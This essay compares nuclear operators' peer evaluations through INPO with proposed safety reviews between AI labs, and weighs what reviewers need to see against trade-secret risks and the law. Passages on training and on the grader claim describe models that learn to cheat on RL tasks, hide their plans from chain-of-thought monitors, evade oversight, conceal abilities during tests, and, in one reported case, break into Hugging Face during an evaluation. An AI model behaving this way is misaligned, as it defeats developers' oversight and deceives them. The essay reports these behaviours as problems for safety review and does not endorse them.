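# Seconded reviewers and the protection of trade secrets in safety reviews between AI labs

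## How nuclear operators review each other's plants with borrowed engineers

A seconded reviewer is someone whom one company lends to a review of another, and who stays on the lender's payroll and returns to it afterwards. Since the early 1980s, US nuclear plant operators have staffed their safety reviews partly with such people through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit that they founded in 1979. Several writers have since proposed that frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, do the same, so that engineers from one lab could check how another trains, tests and secures its models. The obvious obstacle is trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A reviewer who inspects a rival's work goes home knowing something about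 it. Nuclear operators accept this for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

### Why the operators founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a fairly minor fault in its cooling. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, recalls in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that investigators later blamed badly designed instruments and alarms as well as weak emergency training. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that meeting the federal regulator's requirements was not enough. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress. The utilities set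 up the institute, known as INPO, in December 1979.

The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept all its powers. It writes binding rules, inspects plants and fines companies. INPO has no legal authority. Its evaluators measure plants against "performance objectives and criteria" that INPO and the utilities write together and that ask for more than the law does. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO from the beginning, according to INPO's own report for an international treaty review, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

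### One evaluation, step by step

Much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from NRC staff who observed it. In *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant*, Polich (1991) described a visit to the Wisconsin plant that he observed from 9 to 21 September 1990.

An evaluation began with a one-day pre-visit, when the team manager toured the plant, met its managers and asked for documents. Meanwhile, INPO staff in Atlanta compiled a dossier with operating statistics, the last evaluation and the utility's own reports on what it had fixed since. The evaluators used this material and the plant's records to write a plan for each of eight areas, including operations, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They gave extra attention to weaknesses the previous team had found.

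INPO also has to find its borrowed engineers before the visit. In a sister programme, where similar teams review a plant's training courses, INPO fixed a date, chose a team manager, recruited "peer evaluators" and gave each one the parts of the plant's self-assessment that matched their field, according to *INPO Accreditation Training* (Persensky, 1985). *Observation of INPO Accreditation Team Visit at Farley* (Falconer, 1986) reports that the peers had a training and orientation session on the first morning.

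At Point Beach the team numbered 22 evaluators and managers, of whom 18 stayed for both weeks. The lead evaluators first divided the plant among themselves, walked through all of it, including the high-radiation areas, and noted every defect on a blue index card. The maintenance evaluators then picked a sample of 25 to 75 cards, gave copies to the plant and asked whether its staff had already logged those defects and when they expected to fix them. INPO calls this a "challenge". It tests whether the plant's staff notice problems themselves, which a list of defects alone would not show.

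For the rest of the visit the evaluators watched people work without interfering. They picked the most significant jobs of the day, followed them from start to finish where time allowed, and interviewed workers, supervisors and managers. When they saw a breach of procedure, they often said nothing for a day or two, unless someone was in imminent danger, to find out whether it was a habit or a lapse. Polich noted that NRC inspectors would raise it immediately. The team compared notes every evening, and the lead evaluators took the results to their counterparts at the plant. They always presented observations as the team's, never one person's, which presumably makes it easier for an engineer on loan to criticise another company.

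The evaluators left the plant a draft of their written observations. They decided which of them amounted to findings only after returning to Atlanta, where colleagues and department managers reviewed those decisions. About two weeks after the visit, a senior INPO executive and the team manager returned for the exit meeting, where the utility's executives could comment and correct errors. INPO then sent a draft report, the utility answered each finding, and the final report included those answers if INPO accepted them. The utility had to report its progress six months later and again six weeks before the next evaluation.

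Polich was impressed overall but had three reservations. He saw no method for ensuring that a team covered every performance objective, since INPO assumed that trained observers would come across any problems. The field notes were factually accurate but did not always convey how serious the problems were. The report included only significant findings that INPO's senior managers had agreed to.

The report comes with a grade. In 2007 the scale ran from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant with a substantially reduced safety margin, and INPO told the utility's chief executive the grade in private at the exit meeting. No plant had received a 5 for over a decade, and the scale now runs only from 1 to 4. Bradshaw and Gaebel (2021), in a union newsletter, described a two-week visit by 20 evaluators to the plant they call NMP (Nine Mile Point, in New York), which held a grade of 2. The exit meeting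 covered five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the final report was due some weeks later.

INPO evaluated plants about every 17 months in 1991, by GAO's count, and about every two years in 2007. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (Utilities Service Alliance, 2019) describes a pilot in which the full team spent one week at the Prairie Island plant and a second in Atlanta reading and drafting. A smaller group returned in the third week to check the findings with plant staff.

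### Permanent staff, long loans and one-visit peers

Only some members of an INPO review team are engineers from rival companies. In 2007 INPO had about 300 permanent employees, who managed the teams and provided continuity. Some 60 more people were on loan from member utilities or foreign operators, typically for 18 to 24 months, and made up about a third of the technical staff. Teams also included peers, who join for a single visit and then return to their own plants. In 2006 the industry supplied more than 600 peers for plant evaluations and other short visits.

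*Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, which the utilities circulated in 1979, proposed teams of four to six institute staff, whom people from the utilities "may" assist. About six teams, drawn from a total staff of 200, would cover the whole country, visiting every year and spending about a week per reactor. By 2007 the teams had grown to between 15 and 20 people. INPO counted 33 plant evaluations and equivalent international reviews in 2006, which means roughly 500 to 660 places to fill in a year at that team size. INPO's permanent staff of 300, who also accredited training and analysed accidents, would have struggled to fill them alone.

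The share of borrowed members varies from team to team. Lists of accreditation teams from the summer of 1986 show that three of the fourteen members at Farley came from other utilities, and five of the twelve at Maine Yankee did, from Omaha, Florida, New Jersey, Boston and the Tennessee Valley. The Maine Yankee list is in a memo in the same NRC file as Falconer's. INPO people led both teams. Plant evaluation teams may also include a peer from the host utility and an executive from elsewhere in the industry.

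Borrowed engineers bring operating knowledge that quickly goes out of date in a permanent inspectorate. Somebody who ran a control room last month knows which shortcuts crews take and what a well-run shift looks like at another plant. This also gives them credibility with the staff they review. Kevin Davison, the vice president in charge of Prairie Island, described the pilot team there as strong evaluators his staff could learn from, and he expected to take part in other plants' pilots.

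Peer reviewers also take what they learn about another company's methods back to their own stations. INPO lists this as a benefit, whereas an AI lab would consider much the same thing a leak. Ordinary loans of workers between plants spread knowledge in the same way. When the Cook plant in Michigan took in 15 workers from other sites for a refuelling shutdown, its managers told the Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of plant operators, that the lending stations gained good practices.

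### Why operators could open their doors

In 1979 a typical US electric utility sold power in its own territory, at prices that a state commission set. An engineer from Omaha who learned a better maintenance routine in Maine took no customers from the utility there. The utilities also didn't own the most valuable designs, because they bought their reactors from vendors such as Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. All four vendors had people on the committees behind INPO's founding. A visiting peer could mostly learn how to run a vendor's reactor well.

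Operators also had a strong reason to care how the others performed. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Bhardwaj in Live Science, although only one company had had an accident. Marvin Fertel, then head of the industry's policy organisation, told Claims Journal (2010) that INPO helps ensure that no operator does anything to "hurt the industry as a whole". INPO's executives still make this argument. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, adds the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which stalled new construction in the United States and pushed Germany to close its plants.

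Operators also have a financial interest in safety. A reactor that runs safely tends to run more of the time, and recovering from even the simplest emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to the INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed. The typical US plant ran at 63% of capacity in the early 1980s, and the median plant ran at over 91% in 2007. INPO claims some of the credit, and probably deserves it, but its contribution can't be measured from these figures. Every operator was a member, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC was also regulating plants over the same years.

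If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it hard for the plant to get insurance. INPO had never had to do so by 2007. One insurer, a mutual company that the utilities own, reads the evaluation reports with its members' consent.

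From the 1990s, several states opened electricity generation to competition, and some plant owners began to sell into the same markets. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether peer review survives rivalry, and in 2007 INPO said that it had. Utilities were "now in competition in certain areas" but agreed that they had to keep sharing operational information. They withheld cost and power-marketing data and promised not to use what they learned through INPO for commercial advantage. Companies kept lending people after the markets changed, as the 600 peers of 2006 show, but it is harder to know whether they remained as frank. INPO had every reason to say that they did, and outsiders cannot read the reports to see whether they became blander. Competition over electricity prices is also milder than competition over designs.

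Newer companies do compete over designs, and their response to INPO is mixed. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The reasons he heard were mostly cost and rules that INPO wrote for large conventional plants, and none of the firms he quotes complained about trade secrets. INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies, which suggests that its staff want to settle confidentiality first.

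### How the reports stay secret

INPO and its members treat evaluation reports as confidential. A utility does not pass its report to anyone outside the company, and members avoid bringing INPO or its documents into lawsuits. The insurer is one exception, and the NRC is another. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC see their results on site, and if INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure the NRC is notified.

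According to GAO, INPO argued for secrecy on the grounds that people speak less openly if their words may end up in a newspaper, that a utility that has to defend itself in public will aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence, and that publication would turn INPO into a second regulator. INPO benefits from the secrecy, though its first argument is easy to believe.

Since August 1990, the NRC's resident inspectors, who work permanently at each plant, have had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant and check whether it contains a safety problem that the utility has not reported. Under the same rules, they may not take possession of the report, copy it for colleagues or base regulatory action on it. Because the report never enters the agency's files, the public cannot demand it under the Freedom of Information Act.

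The NRC's files did contain other INPO documents, including the reports on accidents and equipment failures that INPO sends to the whole industry. A watchdog group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to get them. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in March 1990 a federal district court held that the reports qualified because the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise of confidence to INPO. On appeal, the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It also set a broader rule that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Information that companies are compelled to give the government remained under an older, stricter test, which the Supreme Court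 relaxed in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

The ruling protects records in an agency's hands from requests by the public. It does not stop a court from ordering a party to produce documents in a lawsuit, and it does not cover what a visiting engineer remembers.

INPO's secrecy sometimes kept safety warnings from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC dropped a public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry in confidence. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO issued a report on the same fault, and they shelved the notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings even when INPO had already alerted the industry.

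### Proposals to copy INPO for AI

The comparison with AI predates the alarms of 2026. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, looked at industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation for lessons that frontier labs could use. Bhardwaj calls the AI firms "hostages of one another", since a disaster at one would discredit the rest, and suggests that they evaluate each other's models before release. He concedes that algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material, and that such industry clubs can turn into cartels or publicity exercises unless public authority backs them.

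David Victor, a professor at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that the big AI labs should build their own version of INPO. He thinks a review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. But he would not copy INPO's central practice of using seconded employees. He writes that relying on them would be difficult because few firms will want to part with key people or "let intellectual property slip away". He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI and would take a good salary to review it. His doubt about secondment deserves weight because he is so close to INPO, though he offers it as a judgement and not as the result of a trial.

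The labs' own plans look more like Wall Street's self-regulation than like INPO. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported. The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, had already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel".

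Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the group's tentative name and says it would probably set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. The plan as reported does not require rivals to lend each other inspectors. One proposal for a FINRA-style regulator, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, does include secondment, but the labs' staff would sit on committees that write audit rules and would not visit competitors.

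Outside review of frontier labs therefore remains voluntary and mostly on the labs' terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, neutral reviewers who work inside a lab for an extended time, but Victor thinks the arrangement lacks independence. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a "Paris call" that commits them to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it.

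More of the large American firms have joined the White House accord, a voluntary pledge to strengthen internal controls that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed in late September 2026. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The passages it quotes give dates but no details of who the auditor would be, what it could look at inside a lab, or how it would protect what it saw.

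OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Elon Musk has suggested peer review before release. But press coverage up to 4 December 2026 does not report that the Standards Authority has launched, or that any other body reviews AI labs with staff on loan from their competitors.

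## What a safety reviewer needs to see in an AI lab, and what a rival could learn from it

Nuclear operators buy their reactor designs from vendors, but a reviewer at a frontier lab would mostly read data, code and settings that the lab itself developed to turn computing power into a model. Some of this material would be of almost no commercial use to a rival's engineer, but other parts would save a rival months, and a visitor could remember them without taking notes.

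### The training pipeline

A lab builds a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reviewer has to look at these stages to check whether the lab trained the model the way the lab says it did, because the finished model contains no record of them.

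The data mix (the sources and their proportions) helps a reviewer judge which dangerous subjects the model may know. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lab could tell outside evaluators what share of its data is dual-use (helpful for both legitimate and harmful work) and how much of that it thinks got past its filters. A rival would care more about how the lab removes duplicates, which contractors supply human-written data, and how it generates and checks synthetic text. An engineer could not memorise a dataset, but would easily remember that a lab had doubled its share of synthetic code.

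RL environments are the practice tasks used in training, such as a broken program with the tests that a repaired version must pass. A reviewer would look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, since a model rewarded for cheating in training may keep doing it. OpenAI recommends that developers clean these datasets with AI agents and also check them by hand, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A competitor's engineer couldn't memorize thousands of environments, but could learn which kinds of task the lab had found worth building, which may have cost the lab more to work out.

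Reward design determines what counts as a good attempt. Some of the scoring is mechanical, such as checking whether tests pass, and some is done by graders, which are language models that score an attempt against written instructions. These instructions are short, and together with their relative weights they show what behaviour the lab is reinforcing.

Compute allocation, the division of computing power between pretraining, RL, experiments and safety work, matters to a reviewer when a lab makes promises about it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some RL training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). To confirm a pause like that, a reviewer would need records of what the lab's computers were doing in those weeks. A few percentages from those records would be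 enough to show a rival where the lab expects its next gains to come from.

A reviewer who asks whether monitoring still works has a reason to ask about architecture, the internal structure of the model. A rival would probably rather see that than anything else in the lab. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make a model harder to supervise by reading its reasoning: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Some architectural changes improved the first ability, as did lower perplexity, which means that the pretrained model predicts text better. RL and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The team calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

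### Evaluations

Test sets let a reviewer check whether a lab's safety tests measure the danger the lab says they measure. A rival would learn less from them than from training methods. The larger risk is that the questions leak into a model's training data and spoil the test, or that questions about pathogens help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI has published part of its test suite for monitoring written reasoning, but other parts rely on private or restricted data.

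Some evaluations reveal commercial facts. Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether AI could automate its research relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used its models, according to the *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A competitor with the results would know roughly how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working and which of its tools helped.

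Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to find the most a model can do. Without seeing them, a reviewer cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the testers stopped too early. Charnock and colleagues note that the software around a model can change its performance significantly while the model stays the same. Techniques that expose a dangerous ability in a test can therefore also improve a product, and a competent engineer who saw them would remember the good ones.

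Raw results include every attempt, even the failures. With full transcripts, a reviewer can spot a broken test or a flattering selection of runs. A rival would learn from the same material how strong an unreleased model is, perhaps when to expect it, and what had not worked. If the lab spent three months on a method that failed, a competitor who knows this can skip those three months, and a reviewer could pass it on by remembering little more than that the method failed.

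### Security

If security material leaks, the danger comes mostly from thieves and saboteurs. Access rules determine who can read the research code and who can reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that bad actors could steal a lab's algorithmic innovations and use them harmfully even if the lab never released a dangerous model. A reviewer therefore has good reason to inspect how well a lab guards its methods, but a leak through the reviewer could do the same damage as a break-in.

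A reviewer needs to see the network design to judge whether a model in training could get out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes that limit what the model may do, on virtual machines, and behind a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. The exact configuration would be much more useful to an attacker than this published outline, but a rival has little use for it because the rival already has its own.

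Incident records show whether any of this works in practice. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30. A reviewer could check a sample of past alerts against these targets, much as INPO's evaluators sampled their index cards. Disclosing the records would mostly embarrass the lab, although some would describe attack methods that worked.

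### What a visitor could carry away

The table sets these items side by side. The last column is a judgement based on how briefly someone could state each item.

| Material | Safety question | What a competitor gains | Can a visitor remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Which dangerous subjects could the model have learned? | Sources, proportions, filtering and synthetic-data methods | The recipe, but not the data |
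| RL environments | Does training reward cheating? | Which kinds of task build which skills | The kinds, but not thousands of tasks |
| Reward design and graders | What behaviour does the lab reinforce? | Scoring instructions and their weights | Yes |
| Compute allocation | Did the lab pause a run, or fund safety work, as it said? | Where the lab expects its next gains | Yes, a few numbers |
| Architecture | Can monitors still follow the model's reasoning? | Efficiency ideas it can copy | Yes, often in a sentence |
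| Test sets | Do the tests measure the danger? | Some saved effort, or a chance to train on the answers | The design, but few of the questions |
| Elicitation methods | Did testers find the model's real limits? | Prompts and tools that also improve products | Mostly |
| Raw results | Do the reported figures match the runs? | The strength of an unreleased model, and what failed | Headline scores and failures, but not transcripts |
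| Access rules | Could an insider or a thief take the weights? | Little, though a thief gains a lot | In outline |
| Network design | Could a model in training reach the internet? | Little, though an attacker gains a lot | In outline |
| Incident records | Did the alarms work, and did staff respond? | Embarrassing stories and some attack methods | The stories, but not the logs |

Many of these items, such as a dataset or a year of logs, are too large to memorize, so a lab can stop a visitor from leaving with them by controlling the computers and the doors. Those controls don't work for an algorithmic insight, an idea about how to train or run a model better, which is often short enough to remember. Lawyers use the term "residual knowledge" for what someone still knows after handing back every document, and everything in the "yes" rows of the table would fall into this category.

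Reviewers can also work out things they were not shown. Evaluators want log-probabilities, the likelihoods that a model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, because they allow more precise measurements from fewer attempts. Charnock and colleagues warn that these likelihoods can also let someone reconstruct details of the model's size and architecture. They add that evaluators who work for several labs might unintentionally pass know-how between them. This would be a stronger worry for a seconded reviewer, whose ordinary job is to build a competing product.

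### The grader claim

Checking even one safety practice can take a reviewer through the most sensitive part of a lab's pipeline. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that it thinks developers should have to write before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. One guideline, as The Indian Express reported it, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A lab that says it has followed this guideline is making a factual claim (the "grader claim") that its graders never see the model's written reasoning during RL.

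It matters because that reasoning, also known as the chain of thought, is one of the few places where a model's intentions can be read. If a model writes down its plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it. But suppose a grader reads the plan and gives the attempt a low score. Training will then discourage both cheating and writing the plan down, and the model may learn only to stop writing it down. The lab would see fewer suspicious plans and might conclude that its model had become more honest.

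In July 2025, around forty researchers from competing labs, including OpenAI and Google, signed a position paper that called the ability to read a model's reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). The issue came up again in September 2026, because the reasoning of OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability".

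A lab can also break the rule without knowing it. Graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning during some of the RL training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI published an analysis arguing that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Redwood, a safety research organisation, wrote the review partly to try out this kind of outside check. The episode is reassuring about OpenAI's candour, but it also suggests that interviewing staff isn't enough, since people can sincerely describe a rule that their software is breaking.

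To check the grader claim, then, a reviewer would have to follow the data:

1. The training configuration lists which graders ran, on which environments and with what weight. The reviewer needs it to know where to look, and it is close to a complete map of the lab's RL programme.
2. The grader code assembles the text that each grader receives. The reviewer has to find the step that removes the reasoning and look for ways around it, such as a summary of the reasoning that the software passes along with the answer. The scoring instructions will usually sit in the same files.
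3. The logs record what the graders actually received during the run. The reviewer samples them and looks for reasoning that should not be there. The logs also show the model's attempts and the scores they got.

The third step works only if the lab kept everything and nobody could edit it. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, for instance in write-once storage, although the reason it gives is to help investigate incidents.

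The limits of sampling also give the reviewer a reason to see more. If a reviewer draws *n* grader inputs at random and finds no reasoning in any of them, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or one in a thousand for 3,000 samples. But the claim is that grader inputs never contain reasoning, and an accident will probably affect only one badly configured environment. If that environment produces one grader call in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain none of its calls about 74% of the time. The reviewer would do much better to sample from every environment, which requires the full list of environments.

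Someone who has built an RL pipeline would know where reasoning tends to slip through and could do all this quickly, but the same person could also make the best use of the scoring instructions on the next screen.

### The price of a leaked insight

A lab that is deciding whether to let such a person in should have some idea of what a leak would cost. One way to estimate it is to convert the insight into months of lead. Suppose that better methods make training *r* times more efficient each year, so that the same computing power goes *r* times as far. After *t* months of ordinary progress, efficiency has risen by a factor of *r* to the power *t*/12. An insight that improves efficiency *g*-fold at a stroke is worth the number of months that ordinary progress would have taken to get there:

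months of lead = 12 · ln(*g*) / ln(*r*)

A 1.2-fold gain is worth about 2.0 months at *r* = 3 but about 1.2 months at *r* = 6, because in a faster field the rival would make up the difference sooner on its own.

The best-known estimate of *r* comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This gives an *r* of about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the figure had reached about 4. He has better information than outsiders but did not show a calculation. An *r* of 6 is an assumption about how fast progress might be if AI systems speed up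 the research.

Amodei also gave a sense of how big insights tend to be. By his account, frontier labs frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. The formula turns these into the following numbers of months:

| Gain in efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
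| 10-fold | 39.9 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 |

If the gains from separate insights multiply, the months they are worth add up. A visitor who left with five independent 1.2-fold improvements would have gained insights worth about ten months at *r* = 3.

For most insights the actual loss should be smaller, because the rival may already have the idea or an equivalent, or the idea may not fit the way the rival trains its models. If there is a 50% chance that the rival lacks the idea and can use it, the expected loss is half the figure in the table. Labs also progress by buying more chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year while methods improve threefold, the combined rate is twelvefold, and a 1.2-fold gain is worth only about 0.9 months of overall progress. But the formula covers only efficiency. It is little help in estimating the loss from an insight that lets a lab train a skill its rival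 could not train however much compute it used, which could be true of some RL environments.

Secrets also lose their value over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has measured how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, from November 2024, it put the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it found an average lag of around three months. The two figures use different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much.

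The lag is only an indirect guide to how long any one method stays secret. Open developers can catch up by finding the same idea, finding a different one or training on the closed model's answers, and a lab's trick may stay secret long after others have managed without it. Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Still, if all the closed labs' secrets together keep them three months to a year ahead of open developers, what a reviewer remembers of one secret is unlikely to be worth much after that. But if the lead is only three months, a leak that shortens it by two is serious.

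### What outside evaluators can conclude from the access they get

Labs already let outsiders examine their models, and what those outsiders can say depends on what they see. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not list what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap. Each combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it and a length of time. (Assurance levels are a separate scale, for how much confidence an audit as a whole can give.)

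At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can question the model before its release and read its answers and written reasoning. They also get snapshots from training and a version without the usual refusals, and they can switch off the safety filters. The lab tells them which topics it excluded from the training data, which safeguards it uses and how well they perform. It may also simply assert something about its own tests, as OpenAI did when it attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. With this access and at least 20 working days, evaluators can find obvious problems and give basic assurance. A clean result is weak evidence that a danger is absent, because no amount of questioning covers everything a user might type.

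At AL2, evaluators can also train the model further on their own data, see log-probabilities and see how the safety filters respond. The lab also describes its own testing methods in detail. Evaluators can then measure performance more precisely and estimate more reliably the most the model could do in the wrong hands. The paper describes this level as "clearly within reach" for frontier labs, although practice was uneven. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test it.

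At AL3, evaluators see the model's internal workings, including its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. They also read the lab's full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the rules on which employees can access what. They can look for abilities the model hides during tests and check the lab's published results against its records. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried evaluating a closed model with this much access.

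All three levels are for finding out what a model can do, while the claim about the grader concerns what the lab did. The AL3 list includes no grader code, run configurations or training logs, though the surrounding text mentions post-training details in general terms. An evaluator with AL3 access might notice that a model was hiding its reasoning, but couldn't tell whether training with the grader had caused this.

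Labs are most protective of information about training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to its safety work is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information", and that some could help malicious actors, so it cannot publish either kind. But according to the Argentine news site Infobae, Anthropic also says that evaluators need access to information about how it trained its models and how the safeguards work. It therefore shows such material to a few outsiders. For an earlier review, it gave METR existing internal documents (some unredacted), written answers, and interviews with key employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's staff now have access close to an employee's, but that Anthropic can still make them redact certain details of its architecture.

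OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors come closer to what the grader claim requires. OpenAI's list of what they may receive "based on what each evaluation needs", quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. One of the four, Apollo Research, will test the claim that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers. For this test, OpenAI will show Apollo relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. thezvi argues that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

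He was more impressed that OpenAI later published how its models' perplexity had changed over time, one of the quantities its own study had linked to reasoning without written steps. A competitor can infer the pace of OpenAI's pretraining from the same numbers.

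## How far the law protects methods that a rival's employee has seen

Anyone may use what a lab publishes, including the perplexity figures that OpenAI released. But a lab that shows a method to a visiting engineer who has promised to keep it secret can sue if she or her employer later uses it. This protection works fairly well when someone copies files but badly when someone remembers the method. Antitrust law separately restricts what competitors may tell each other, even when both want to share.

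### The trade-secret test

A US company can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, and nearly every state has a similar law. The Act's definition of a trade secret, in the official text on GovInfo, covers almost any kind of technical or business information, "whether tangible or intangible", so it can include an idea as well as a document. To qualify, the information must have economic value because other people do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

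A lab's scoring instructions for its graders would probably pass the first test, and so could the knowledge that an experiment had failed. But marking common knowledge as confidential does not make it a secret. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that specialises in such cases, warns that AI companies tend to claim too much as trade secrets.

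An owner can show a secret to a competitor's employee and still pass the second test. Companies regularly show secrets to suppliers and partners, and courts ask whether the recipients had a duty to protect the secrets. An owner who discloses a secret to people without such a duty loses the right to it, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Protection depends greatly on the wording of the confidentiality agreement. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a small technology company explained its disk-drive methods in meetings, under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing afterwards which spoken information was confidential. It did not, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost protection. Safety reviews rely heavily on interviews, so a lab that signed similar terms could lose its rights to anything its staff explained aloud and did not later confirm in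 writing. Some courts have also refused to protect a secret after the agreement covering it expired, so a two-year confidentiality term is a poor choice.

Under the DTSA, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or by disclosing or using it in breach of a duty. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. A seconded reviewer acquires the secret properly because the lab showed it to her, so she and her employer can misappropriate it only by later disclosing or using it.

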